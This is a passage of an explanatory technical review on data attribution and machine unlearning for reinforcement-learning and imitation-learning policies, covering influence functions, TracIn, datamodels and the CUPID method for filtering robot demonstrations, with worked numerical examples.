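# Machine unlearning and data attribution for reinforcement learning policies

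## How does experience shape a policy, and why remove some of it afterwards?

Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data changed a machine learning model or its behaviour. Machine unlearning tries to remove such a change without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers developed both mainly for models that classify images or process text, and have more recently applied them to policies. A policy is a learned rule that maps what a robot, a self-driving car or a game-playing program observes to what it does.

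A policy learns its behavior from recorded experience. Some of that experience may be mistaken, dangerous, out of date or planted by an attacker, and some may belong to people who no longer want it used. Often nobody notices these problems until training is over.

### Learning at a junction

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) trains a program to drive a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The route is a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The program is the *agent*, and the simulated road is its *environment*. Five times a second, the agent reads the *state*, here seven coarse measurements such as speed, position in the lane and distance to an object ahead. It then picks one of nine *actions*, each combining steering (left, straight or right) with throttle, coasting or brake. The simulator returns the next state and a *reward*, a number that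 scores the step. The car earns one point per metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal. It loses 0.1 per decision, and 100 if its centre leaves the road, which also ends the attempt.

A recorded step has the form (state, action, reward, next state). The steps of one attempt, or episode, make up a *trajectory*. *Experience* means either a recorded step or a whole trajectory.

Training aims at the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

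$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For the junction car it is 0.98, so a reward five seconds (25 decisions) away is multiplied by about 0.6. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner.

The last basic term is the action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The junction car's program keeps a table with one such number for every state and action, and its policy is to take the action with the highest number. Each new step corrects one entry of the table:

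$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket contains the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The update adds a fraction of this difference, set by the step size $\alpha$, to the old estimate. If the step ended the episode, there is no next action, so the discounted value is zero.

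In training episode 435, the car went straight with the throttle open and left the road. That step lowered the value of "straight with throttle" in that state from 41.65 to 32.53. The penalty was 100, but the value fell by only about nine because the learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks with every update of the same state and action. In the finished table, the value of "left with brake" is 6.14 higher than that of "straight with throttle" in that state, so the trained car brakes and steers left. Every update uses the best value of the next state, so a change in one entry can also affect the values of the states that lead there. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, in which each experience slightly shifts many weights instead of changing a single entry.

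### Where the data come from

In *online reinforcement learning*, the agent collects data with its current policy, learns from them and then collects more. The junction car mostly learns this way, though Irfan and colleagues also gave it demonstrations from a rule-based teacher. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no new interaction. Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TRAJDELETER*, give the example of a hospital that wants a policy for recommending treatments but cannot let a half-trained agent experiment on patients. The recordings may come from experts, hand-written controllers or even random behaviour, because the recorded rewards distinguish good steps from bad ones. An offline version of the junction car would learn from a stored log of drives, including crashes, and would not use the simulator until training was over.

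*Imitation learning* trains a policy without rewards, by having it copy recorded demonstrations that pair each state with the action the driver took. According to *DriveMLP* (2026), it is the dominant way to train driving planners because it scales to large collections of human driving. Its weakness is that the policy copies whatever the recordings contain. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes driving demonstrations as costly to collect, often noisy and sometimes suboptimal.

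An observation's influence depends on how the data were collected. Removing one recording from a fixed set leaves the others unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) describes how, in online learning, a single observation updates the learner and thereby changes which data come next. Without the accident in episode 435, the junction car would probably have driven straight ahead there more often, and the later part of its log would contain different drives.

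### Attribution, unlearning and the retrained policy

The plainest measure of what an experience did is its *leave-one-out effect*: remove it, repeat the training, and see how some outcome changes. If $f$ is the outcome of interest, $\pi$ the trained policy and $\pi_{-z}$ the policy trained without experience $z$, the effect is

$$f(\pi_{-z}) - f(\pi).$$

For the junction car, let $f$ be the lead of "left with brake" over "straight with throttle". With every record included, $f$ is 6.14. When Irfan and colleagues replayed the training log without the accident of episode 435, $f$ fell to −1.49. Removing that single record, among the 344,627 updates in that stage of training, therefore changed $f$ by −7.63 and reversed the decision.

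They could compute this exactly because replaying updates to a table is fast, and because they left all the later records unchanged. This is rarely possible with neural networks. Online reinforcement learning often takes millions of interactions (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *RL-IF*), and nobody can repeat such a run once for every experience. Attribution methods therefore estimate each experience's effect as a number called its influence score.

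Unlearning starts after someone has chosen which data's influence to remove. That data is the *forget set*, and the rest is the *retain set*. The forget set may be a single trajectory, all of one person's contributions, or every experience from one environment. Gong and colleagues define an unlearning method as one that takes the trained agent, the data and the forget set, and returns an agent that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set.

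The usual reference point is a policy trained from scratch on the retain set, because it has never been exposed to the forget set and so can't contain anything learned from it. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead counts an environment as forgotten when the agent performs badly in it. Most proposals still include a comparison with retraining.

Developers also want to avoid retraining because it takes more computation as the policy and dataset grow, and regular removal requests would mean doing it repeatedly. The method of Gong and colleagues took about 1.5% as long as retraining. Sometimes retraining is impossible. For large language models, the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) lists missing training pipelines, missing records of where data came from and insufficient computing power as obstacles. It concludes that retraining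 should still define unlearning even where nobody can carry it out, and that developers who use a weaker standard should say so.

Robots that learn from people add a further obstacle. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a robot in a shared home that several residents correct over several weeks. To find out how the robot would have behaved without one resident's corrections, the operator would have to ask all the other residents to repeat theirs on a robot which that resident had never corrected.

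### Why deleting the record is not enough

If a developer erases the accident of episode 435 from the log, the table of values does not change, and the car still brakes and steers left. Training has already used that record to adjust the values, and the car chooses its actions from the table without reading the log. The same holds for a neural network, where training adjusts weights instead of table values.

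Deletion still matters when training continues, because many systems keep old experiences in a buffer and go on learning from them. In simulations with scripted users, Pathak and Krishna continued training a robot after one user, whose preferred route all the others opposed, had left. The habit the robot had learned from that user shrank to 15% of its initial size and then stayed there, because the user's old corrections were still in the buffer. When those corrections were deleted too, the habit shrank to 2%. A user's influence can also remain in other people's data. If one user has taught the robot to use the lower of two gaps in a wall, the next user corrects a robot that already heads for the lower gap, so those corrections reflect the first user's teaching.

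Some regulators already treat stored data and the model trained on it as separate things to erase. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on EU privacy law, says in an opinion on AI models that an authority that finds unlawful processing may order the developer to erase part of a dataset (EDPB, 2024). Where that is not possible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, and may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. In the United States, the facial-recognition company Clarifai deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission may use such remedies less in future. One of its commissioners said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures",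 according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026).

### Reasons for removing experience

Bad demonstrations are the most direct safety reason for removing experience from a policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, used 130 demonstrations to train a robot arm to set down a cup. Thirty of them taught it to let go at the wrong point, so that the cup fell over. These 30 showed a consistent and plausible way of doing the task wrong, and the policy learned it along with the right way.

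A developer should not remove every experience that ended badly, because whether an experience is harmful depends on what the policy learns from it. In the last stage of the junction car's training, 75,614 updates recorded a safety or task event, from touching the edge of the lane to leaving the road. The car reached the goal from 33 of 40 test starts with all of these updates and from none without them. An imitation learner would copy a crash in its demonstrations, but in a reinforcement learner's log the crash carries a penalty, which teaches the car to stay on the road.

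Poisoned data are training data that someone has altered or added to damage the policy. Gong and colleagues list removing such data among the main uses of unlearning, since it could repair an agent faster than retraining. Tampering with rewards can be enough to damage a policy. When Irfan and colleagues kept every record but removed the penalties, the car again failed to reach the goal from any of the 40 starts, leaving the road every time.

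Experience also goes out of date. A new road layout, for example, can make a previously correct habit dangerous. In the slides for their conference talk, Ye and colleagues name autonomous driving and robotics as fields where outdated or incorrect knowledge could lead to unsafe behaviour.

The remaining motives are legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have their personal data erased, and policies absorb personal data less obviously than a photo archive does. Ye and colleagues describe a navigation agent that learns the locations of restricted areas from the street photographs it trains on. The right to use a person's corrections to a household robot may end when that person moves out or withdraws consent. Copyright raises a similar problem for trajectories without a clear owner.

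### Better behaviour and no trace

These motives call for different results. An engineer who removes a dangerous demonstration wants the policy to act better, and may not care whether statistical traces of the demonstration remain. A person who withdraws consent wants all such traces gone, even if the robot becomes less skilled.

Li and colleagues tested the same edited policies for both safety and privacy. One edit briefly retrained the arm's policy toward correct actions at the moments where the bad demonstrations had gone wrong. The arm then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 for a policy retrained without the bad demonstrations, so the edit was close to a success for safety. Privacy did not improve. A membership attack, which uses a policy's errors to infer which demonstrations it was trained on, still perfectly separated the 30 deleted demonstrations from ones outside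 the training set. The attack scored 1.000 both before and after the edit, compared with an average of 0.639 on the retrained policies. A second method pushed the policy to fit the deleted demonstrations worse. In one of three independently trained policies, this lowered the attack's score to the level of retraining, but the arm's actions ended up further from those of the retrained policy than they had been before the edit.

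The two aims can also conflict over a single record. Suppose the footage of the accident in episode 435 came from a real car whose owner asked for its removal. Perfect unlearning would then produce a policy that goes straight with the throttle open, the action that took the car off the road. Perfect removal does not guarantee privacy either. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) cites a result by Cohen and colleagues on a task that is safe if nobody deletes anything, but where a few deletions let an attacker reconstruct almost all of the remaining data.

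### From finding to deployment

A developer who wants to repair a policy this way first has to find the harmful data. This takes attribution, because the recorded outcome is a poor guide to which data did the harm. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a version history that links each model to its data, so that engineers can trace a drop in performance to the data they added or removed. The developer then removes the influence of the harmful data from the policy, either by retraining or by a method that takes less computation. Finally, the developer has to choose a test that matches the aim, since a policy can pass a test for better behaviour and fail a test for traces of the removed data, or the reverse.

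The last step is to decide whether the edited policy may go back into use, which comparisons on stored data can only partly settle. The edit that brought the arm to 18 successes in 20 attempts closed only a quarter of the measured gap between the edited policy's actions and those of a retrained policy. Li and colleagues learned how well the edited policy handled the cup only by running it on the robot.

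## How is an experience's influence estimated when the training data are fixed?

When the training data are fixed, an experience's leave-one-out effect is well defined, but measuring it takes one training run per record. Researchers first developed ways to avoid retraining for every record in supervised learning, where each example comes with a known correct answer. Imitation learning fits this setting because the demonstrator's action serves as the correct answer for each recorded state. Only a few studies have tried to adapt the methods to reinforcement learning from a stored log, which does not quite fit.

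### Differentiating the trained model

Statisticians developed influence-based diagnostics in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) extended them to neural networks.

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, meaning the error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss, $\bar L(\theta)$. Instead of deleting $z$, give it a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

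$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, \bar L(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) \,\big]$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla \bar L(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$. The first term changes because the parameters move. Its rate of change is $H \, d\hat\theta_\epsilon/d\epsilon$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The second term contributes $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The two must cancel, so

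$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient describes how hard $z$ pulls on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian describes how easily the rest of the data lets them move. In the original average, $z$ has weight $1/n$, so deleting it means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. For any outcome $f$, the predicted leave-one-out effect is

$$f(\pi_{-z}) - f(\pi) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

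For example, ten demonstrations might show how to steer at one spot on a road, nine at 0 degrees and one at 10. The policy is a single number $\theta$, and the loss for a demonstrated angle $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, so the $\theta$ that minimizes the average loss is the mean, 1 degree. Deleting the outlier lowers the mean to 0, a change of exactly −1. In the formula, $H$ is 1 and the outlier's gradient is $1 - 10 = -9$, so the predicted change is $-9/10 = -0.9$.

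The gap arises because the influence function approximates a nonlinear response with a linear one. Giving the outlier extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the angle by $9\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, but the influence function uses only the slope at $\epsilon = 0$, which gives $9\epsilon$. With 1,000 demonstrations and a single outlier, the prediction would be within 0.1% of the true change.

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is impractical to invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla f$ with Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then need only one dot product per training example. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, their predictions closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network whose training had not converged, the correlation between predictions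 and retraining results was 0.86.

They also used the scores to debug a model they had trained to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included only four children, three of whom had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many other children. For one such error, the four children's scores were 30 to 40 times larger than those of the next most influential patients. It had not been obvious from the model's learned weights that age was the problem.

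### Adding up changes during training

The derivation above assumes that training has reached a minimum, and developers usually stop training a neural network before it gets there. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which follows the training run instead. In plain gradient descent, a step on example $z_t$ with step size $\eta_t$ is

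$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$$

If the step is small, $f$ changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$f(\theta_t) - f(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$$

TracIn adds up this product over all the steps that used the example:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

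Garima and colleagues take $f$ to be the loss on a test example, so a positive score means that training on $z$ lowered that loss. In practice, training uses batches because training on one example at a time would be far too slow, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes. Each example in a batch of $b$ examples then gets a $1/b$ share of the step.

The full sum needs the parameters at every step, but developers normally save only occasional checkpoints, so the practical version computes the products at those. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this can make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint also affects the results. When Garima and colleagues looked for photos that they had deliberately mislabelled, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one.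 The top 20% of the method's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled photos, while the top 20% of the rival methods' rankings contained fewer than half.

TracIn ignores how later training steps change an example's effect, as the steering policy illustrates. Suppose the policy starts at 0 degrees, $f$ is the steering angle, and training makes one pass with a step size of 0.1. If the outlier comes last, the angle stays at 0 through the other nine demonstrations and then moves to 1. If the outlier comes first, the angle jumps to 1 and the nine later steps each shrink it by a tenth, leaving it at 0.39. TracIn gives the outlier a score of −1 in both cases, but skipping the outlier's step would change the final angle by −1 in the first case and −0.39 in the second.

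An older method called SGD-influence corrects for this. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives its formula. The method multiplies the example's gradient by a factor $(I - \eta_t H_t)$ for every later step, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of that step's batch. In the steering example, each factor is 0.9, and the product of nine such factors is the correct 0.39. The method requires extra computation for every later step of training.

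### Fitting a formula to many retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, do retrain, but they make every run informative about all the examples at once. They train many models on random subsets of the data and record the outcome for each. They then fit a linear formula

$$f(S) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

where $S$ is the subset and $w_i$ estimates how much including example $i$ raises the outcome. (The leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign.) A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, on the assumption that a given prediction depends on few examples.

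They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photos. The fitted formulas predicted the average output of models trained on new halves with a correlation above 0.99. They also used the formulas to show that half of the test photos would each be misclassified if fewer than 200 well-chosen training photos were removed.

These weights describe datasets of the sampled size. A random half of the ten steering demonstrations has a mean of 2 degrees if it includes the outlier and 0 if it doesn't, so the outlier gets a weight of 2, twice its effect in the full set. The weights are also averaged over random starting points, so they describe what the training procedure tends to produce, while a developer may care more about the one policy about to go into a car. But the main obstacle is computing time. Each CIFAR-10 classifier took 17 seconds to train.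 If a policy took an hour, 300,000 runs would keep one processor busy for 34 years.

### What changes with a reinforcement learner's log

In supervised learning the correct answer for an example never changes, but in the junction car's update the answer includes the value of the best next action, which is estimated from other experiences. Deleting one record therefore changes the answers for others, and the influence function has no fixed average loss to differentiate. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason most supervised methods do not carry over directly.

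Suppose a log contains only one route to a reward of 100, three steps long, and the learner values anything unrecorded at zero. With a discount factor of 0.98, the first state is worth about 96. Deleting any one of the three records breaks the route and reduces that value to zero, so the first two records, which carry no reward, affect it as much as the last.

Replay buffers add a second complication because a learner may draw the same stored experience many times, each time with different parameters and a different target. A method like TracIn would have to log every draw and add up the contributions, which may have opposite signs.

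### Medical records that sway an evaluation

*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) dealt with the first complication exactly, in a restricted setting. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected with one policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform. To value an action, the paper's estimator takes similar recorded steps and averages each one's reward plus the estimated value of what the new policy would do next.

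The influence of a recorded step is the change in the policy's estimated value when that step is removed from the data. For this estimator and for linear ones, they derived formulas that calculate the change across all affected states without refitting. Their procedure flags any step whose removal changes the estimate by more than 5%. If a flagged step leads to a situation with no similar records, the data cannot support an evaluation. Otherwise, an expert judges whether the step is typical.

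In a cancer simulator, the procedure flagged nothing when the data were plentiful, and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With too little data, it flagged a dead end, and the estimate was off by 38%. In two other datasets, it flagged steps that an expert would have to judge. The error was 8% in the dataset where those steps were typical responses to treatment and 23% in the one where they came from unusual patients.

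They then applied the method to intensive-care records of 346 patients with dangerously low blood pressure. It flagged six of the 6,863 recorded steps. One of them, a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure, moved the estimate by 29%. An intensive-care doctor reviewed the readings before and after the drop and concluded that it was probably a measurement error or a brief, harmless episode. Another flagged step had incorrect treatment timestamps. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither step was still influential.

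This is the most convincing use of influence scores on a reinforcement learning log so far, because a person could confirm what the scores identified. But they measure what influenced an evaluation of a policy, not what led the policy to behave as it does, a distinction Rege makes in a table of attribution studies. The scores also depend on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues analysed the same simulated data with three other estimators, each had a different set of most influential trajectories.

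### Retraining without a group of trajectories

Deshmukh and colleagues asked the question about the policy itself in *Explaining RL decisions with trajectories* (2023). Their method has these steps:

1. A sequence model turns each trajectory in an offline dataset into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors.
3. For each cluster, the developer trains a new policy on all the data except that cluster.
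4. To explain a decision, the method looks for clusters whose removal changes the chosen action. Among these it favours the ones whose removal changes the dataset least.

Measuring the effects of ten clusters by actually retraining takes ten extra training runs, which is feasible. The explanation is coarser, though, because it identifies a whole cluster.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work, rewriting most of the code because the original was not public. In a small grid world with 60 trajectories, some clusters corresponded to recognisable behaviour, such as falling into lava. Distant trajectories could also affect a decision. Because the original human study was so limited, they could not support the claim that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision.

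Another original claim was that removing data never raises the policy's estimated value at the start of an episode. If that were always true, no cluster would be harmful. It held in four of the five environments. In the grid world, the estimate fell only slightly, from 0.307 with all the data to between 0.287 and 0.305 without one cluster. The exception was the video game Q\*Bert, where the policy trained without one of the clusters had the highest estimate. These are the learner's own estimates, so they don't establish whether that policy played better.

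### Masking part of the network

Hiraoka and colleagues avoid retraining by training only part of the agent on each experience. In their experiments, the policy and the value estimate each consist of 20 small networks whose outputs the agent combines. They assign each experience a random mask that switches off about half of the 20, and training on that experience updates only the rest. To estimate how the agent would perform without the experience, they flip the mask and run the half that never trained on it. The influence score is that half's performance minus the whole agent's, which has the same sign as the leave-one-out effect.

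In early trials, a single experience had a negligible effect on performance, so they gave one mask to each block of 5,000 consecutive experiences. They tested the method on simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. For a humanoid robot, scoring the blocks throughout training took under two days. They estimated that leave-one-out retraining, leaving out one block at a time, would have taken 462 days.

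Some of the harmful blocks contained stumbles and falls. Hiraoka and colleagues then repaired the agents by switching to the flipped mask that gave the highest return. In the two worst of ten runs with a one-legged hopping robot, this raised the average return from about 1,000 to more than 3,000.

The evidence that the scores are accurate is weaker than the evidence that they take little compute. Hiraoka and colleagues checked that the half of the network trained on an experience fits it better than the other half does, which was true for more than 90% of experiences in the value estimate and more than 70% in the policy. Hiraoka and colleagues did not compare the scores with actual retraining. Their check shows that the masks separate the data to some degree, but it doesn't show that a score of −200 means retraining would lower return by 200 points. The repair also picks the best of many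 half-networks by measured return, so some of the gain could come from that selection.

The flipped half of the network never trains on the experience directly, but it learns from targets that other parts of the network compute, and those parts may have trained on the experience. The proof that the flipped half is free of the experience's influence rules this out with a strong assumption, that each masked network depends almost entirely on its own experience, even though the random masks of any two experiences share about half of their settings. The method also cannot be used on a policy that has already been trained without masks.

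The early methods for policies trained on a fixed log of rewards have had few direct successors, and later work has mostly addressed other settings. *TREX* (2026) applies trajectory-based explanations to agents with several objectives. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts TracIn to agents that collect their own data. Most of the newer studies in Rege's table also concern such agents or the training of language models.

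### Where the estimates go wrong

The inverse-Hessian formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points and directions that curve downward, so the formula may be unstable. To address this, Koh and Liang add a constant to the Hessian, which amounts to analysing a slightly different model. Rege cites work by Bae and colleagues showing that influence functions, as used in practice, often approximate something other than retraining without the example. The true effect can also be hard to detect, because two training runs on identical data may produce noticeably different networks, and a single example's effect can be smaller than that difference.

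Deng and colleagues tested the accuracy of methods that follow the training run. They compared the methods' scores with the effect of repeating the run with the same batches in the same order, but leaving one example out of one update. This effect is easier to predict than the effect of retraining from a new random start. Their main finding concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW. AdamW scales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares, so leaving out an example also changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of SGD-influence that accounts for this. The numbers below are rank correlations with the true effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

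| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
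| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The corrected formula improves the scores in every setting, but at high learning rates they are still nearly useless for some models. Each training step adds a small error because the method approximates a curve with a straight line, and larger steps add larger errors. These errors build up over the rest of training, so scores are most reliable for examples from the last few steps and least reliable for early ones.

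That is a drawback in reinforcement learning, where training runs are long. Hiraoka and colleagues found that the experiences that most distorted their agents' value estimates tended to be old, and this kind of score would work worst on old experiences. Deng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning and list it as an open question whether the same pattern appears there.

The last source of error matters most for unlearning, because a forget set usually contains many experiences. Suppose five of the ten steering demonstrations steer 10 degrees, so the policy outputs 5. Removing all five changes the angle by −5, but the influence function estimates −0.5 for each, a total of only −2.5. Near-copies cause the same kind of undercount even with exact retraining. Garima and colleagues note that deleting one copy may change nothing, although the copies together matter a great deal.

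With a chain of steps, adding up the individual effects leads to the opposite mistake and overstates the combined effect. In the three-step route to the reward, each record has an effect of −96, for a total of −288, but deleting all three has an effect of only −96. Gottesman and colleagues often saw such sequences in their data and suggested showing the expert just one step from each. A driving log could easily contain both patterns, with many similar drives along the same road and a long chain of decisions within each drive.

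*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds the next term of the approximation for groups, which improved the match with retraining in linear models. For the five steering demonstrations, this term would bring the estimate from −2.5 to −3.75, still well short of −5. A developer with a list of suspicious experiences should therefore treat the scores as a shortlist and, where possible, retrain once without the whole group before concluding that it caused the damage.

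## Which demonstrations make a robot fail?

An attribution method traces an outcome back to the demonstrations used in training, so developers must first choose which outcome to measure. For a policy trained by imitation, the most convenient one is copying error, which measures how far the policy's actions differ from a person's on demonstrations kept out of training. Developers can compute it without running the robot, but a robot whose policy has a low copying error can still fail at its task.

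Demonstrations cover only the states the demonstrator reached. Someone who always drives in the middle of the lane records no examples of steering back from the edge. A policy trained on those drives may steer almost correctly in the middle, but each small error moves the car towards states with fewer recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger. Copying error doesn't capture this because it is measured on the states the driver reached, while the car has to act in states its own errors led to. A policy that makes an unrecoverable error in 1% of steps would be right 99% of the time on held-out demonstrations but finish only 13% of tasks that take 200 steps.

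Whether a demonstration succeeded is no better a guide to whether it will make a robot fail. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, used only demonstrations that completed the task, yet some of them lowered the success rate of policies trained on them.

### From failed runs back to demonstrations

CUPID starts from rollouts, which are runs of the policy in its environment:

1. Train a policy on all $n$ demonstrations.
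2. Run it $m$ times, and give each rollout a return of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. Estimate how a change in the policy's parameters would change its expected return.
4. Use an influence function to estimate how extra weight on each demonstration would change the parameters, and through them the expected return.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and train a new policy.

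The third step looks impossible at first, because success depends on friction, weight and contact, and the developer has no formula for these to differentiate. An identity from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, gets around this. The probability of a rollout $\tau$ is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, of each action, and of each state that follows. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on the parameters $\theta$. The physics therefore drops out of the gradient. Writing $J$ for the expected return and $R(\tau)$ for the return of one rollout,

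$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a'|s')$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a'$ in state $s'$. The expectation is over the policy's own rollouts, so an average over the $m$ recorded ones estimates it. Putting this average into the influence function gives the score of a demonstration $\xi$:

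$$\Psi(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Big[-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(s,a)\Big]$$

The demonstration has $T$ steps $(s,a)$, and the $i$-th rollout $\tau_i$ has steps $(s',a')$. The copying loss on one demonstrated step is $\ell(s,a)$, and $H$ is the Hessian of the average copying loss. The bracketed term estimates how much the log-probability of one action in the rollout would rise if one demonstrated step were given extra weight. After multiplying by the return, support for a successful rollout counts in the demonstration's favour, and support for a failed one counts against it.

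A positive score means that giving the demonstration more weight would raise the expected return. The predicted effect of leaving the demonstration out is the negative of the score, divided by $n$.

A simplified version of one of the hardware experiments illustrates the formula. The robot slides a box to its destination in 80 demonstrations and picks it up in 40. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of sliding, so that after training it slides two times out of three. If sliding always fails and picking up always succeeds, the expected return is −1/3. Each sliding demonstration then scores −2/3 and each pick-up scores 4/3. The formula predicts that deleting one sliding demonstration raises the expected return by 0.0056, and retraining on the other 119 gives the same figure to four decimals. If the robot slid the box and failed in every rollout, the scores would be −1/2 and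 1, which put the demonstrations in the same order, so CUPID can work even when no rollout succeeds.

Real policies require further approximations. Agia and colleagues used diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. These policies provide no simple expression for $\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting the training loss worked poorly, because the demonstrated steps with the most influence rarely resembled the rollout steps they were supposed to explain. Agia and colleagues therefore replaced both $\log\pi_\theta$ and $\ell$ with the squared size of the network's output, which had worked better for image generators. They also compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers and approximated the Hessian, so the computed scores only loosely approximate the exact formula. The main evidence for the scores is the success rate of retrained policies,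 which tests the choice of a whole group of demonstrations but not any individual score.

### What filtering did in simulation

RoboMimic is a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks with demonstrations from people of varying skill. Agia and colleagues used three of its tasks, "Lift", "Square" and "Transport", with 300 demonstrations each. "Transport", the hardest, needs two arms. They scored the data with 100 rollouts and tested each setting with 500, averaging over three random seeds.

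Filtering clearly helped only in "Transport". In "Lift", the policy succeeded every time with all the data, and about 15% of the demonstrations would have been enough. In "Square", removing almost any demonstration lowered success.

The best policies came from a variant that averages the CUPID score with a quality measure that penalises demonstrations with erratic influence scores. On the "Transport" task, a policy trained with this variant outperformed the published diffusion policy while using under 33% of the 300 demonstrations and under 10% of the parameters. This result comes from one task and the combined score, so it does not mean that two thirds of robot data can generally be discarded.

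DemInf, a rival method, keeps demonstrations whose actions are varied but predictable from the state. People rated the data it kept higher than the data CUPID kept, yet policies trained on CUPID's data succeeded at least as often. The combined variant also beat an "oracle" that selected demonstrations by the human ratings in three of five comparisons. The demonstrations that look most skilful are evidently not always the most useful for training.

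### A brittle strategy and a misleading background

The hardware experiments used a Franka robot arm, with 25 rollouts to score the data and 25 to test each new policy. In the first experiment, the arm had to tie a rope in a figure of eight. The 160 demonstrations ranged from smooth to hesitant, with retries. CUPID raised the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and adding new ones, and the combined variant raised it further.

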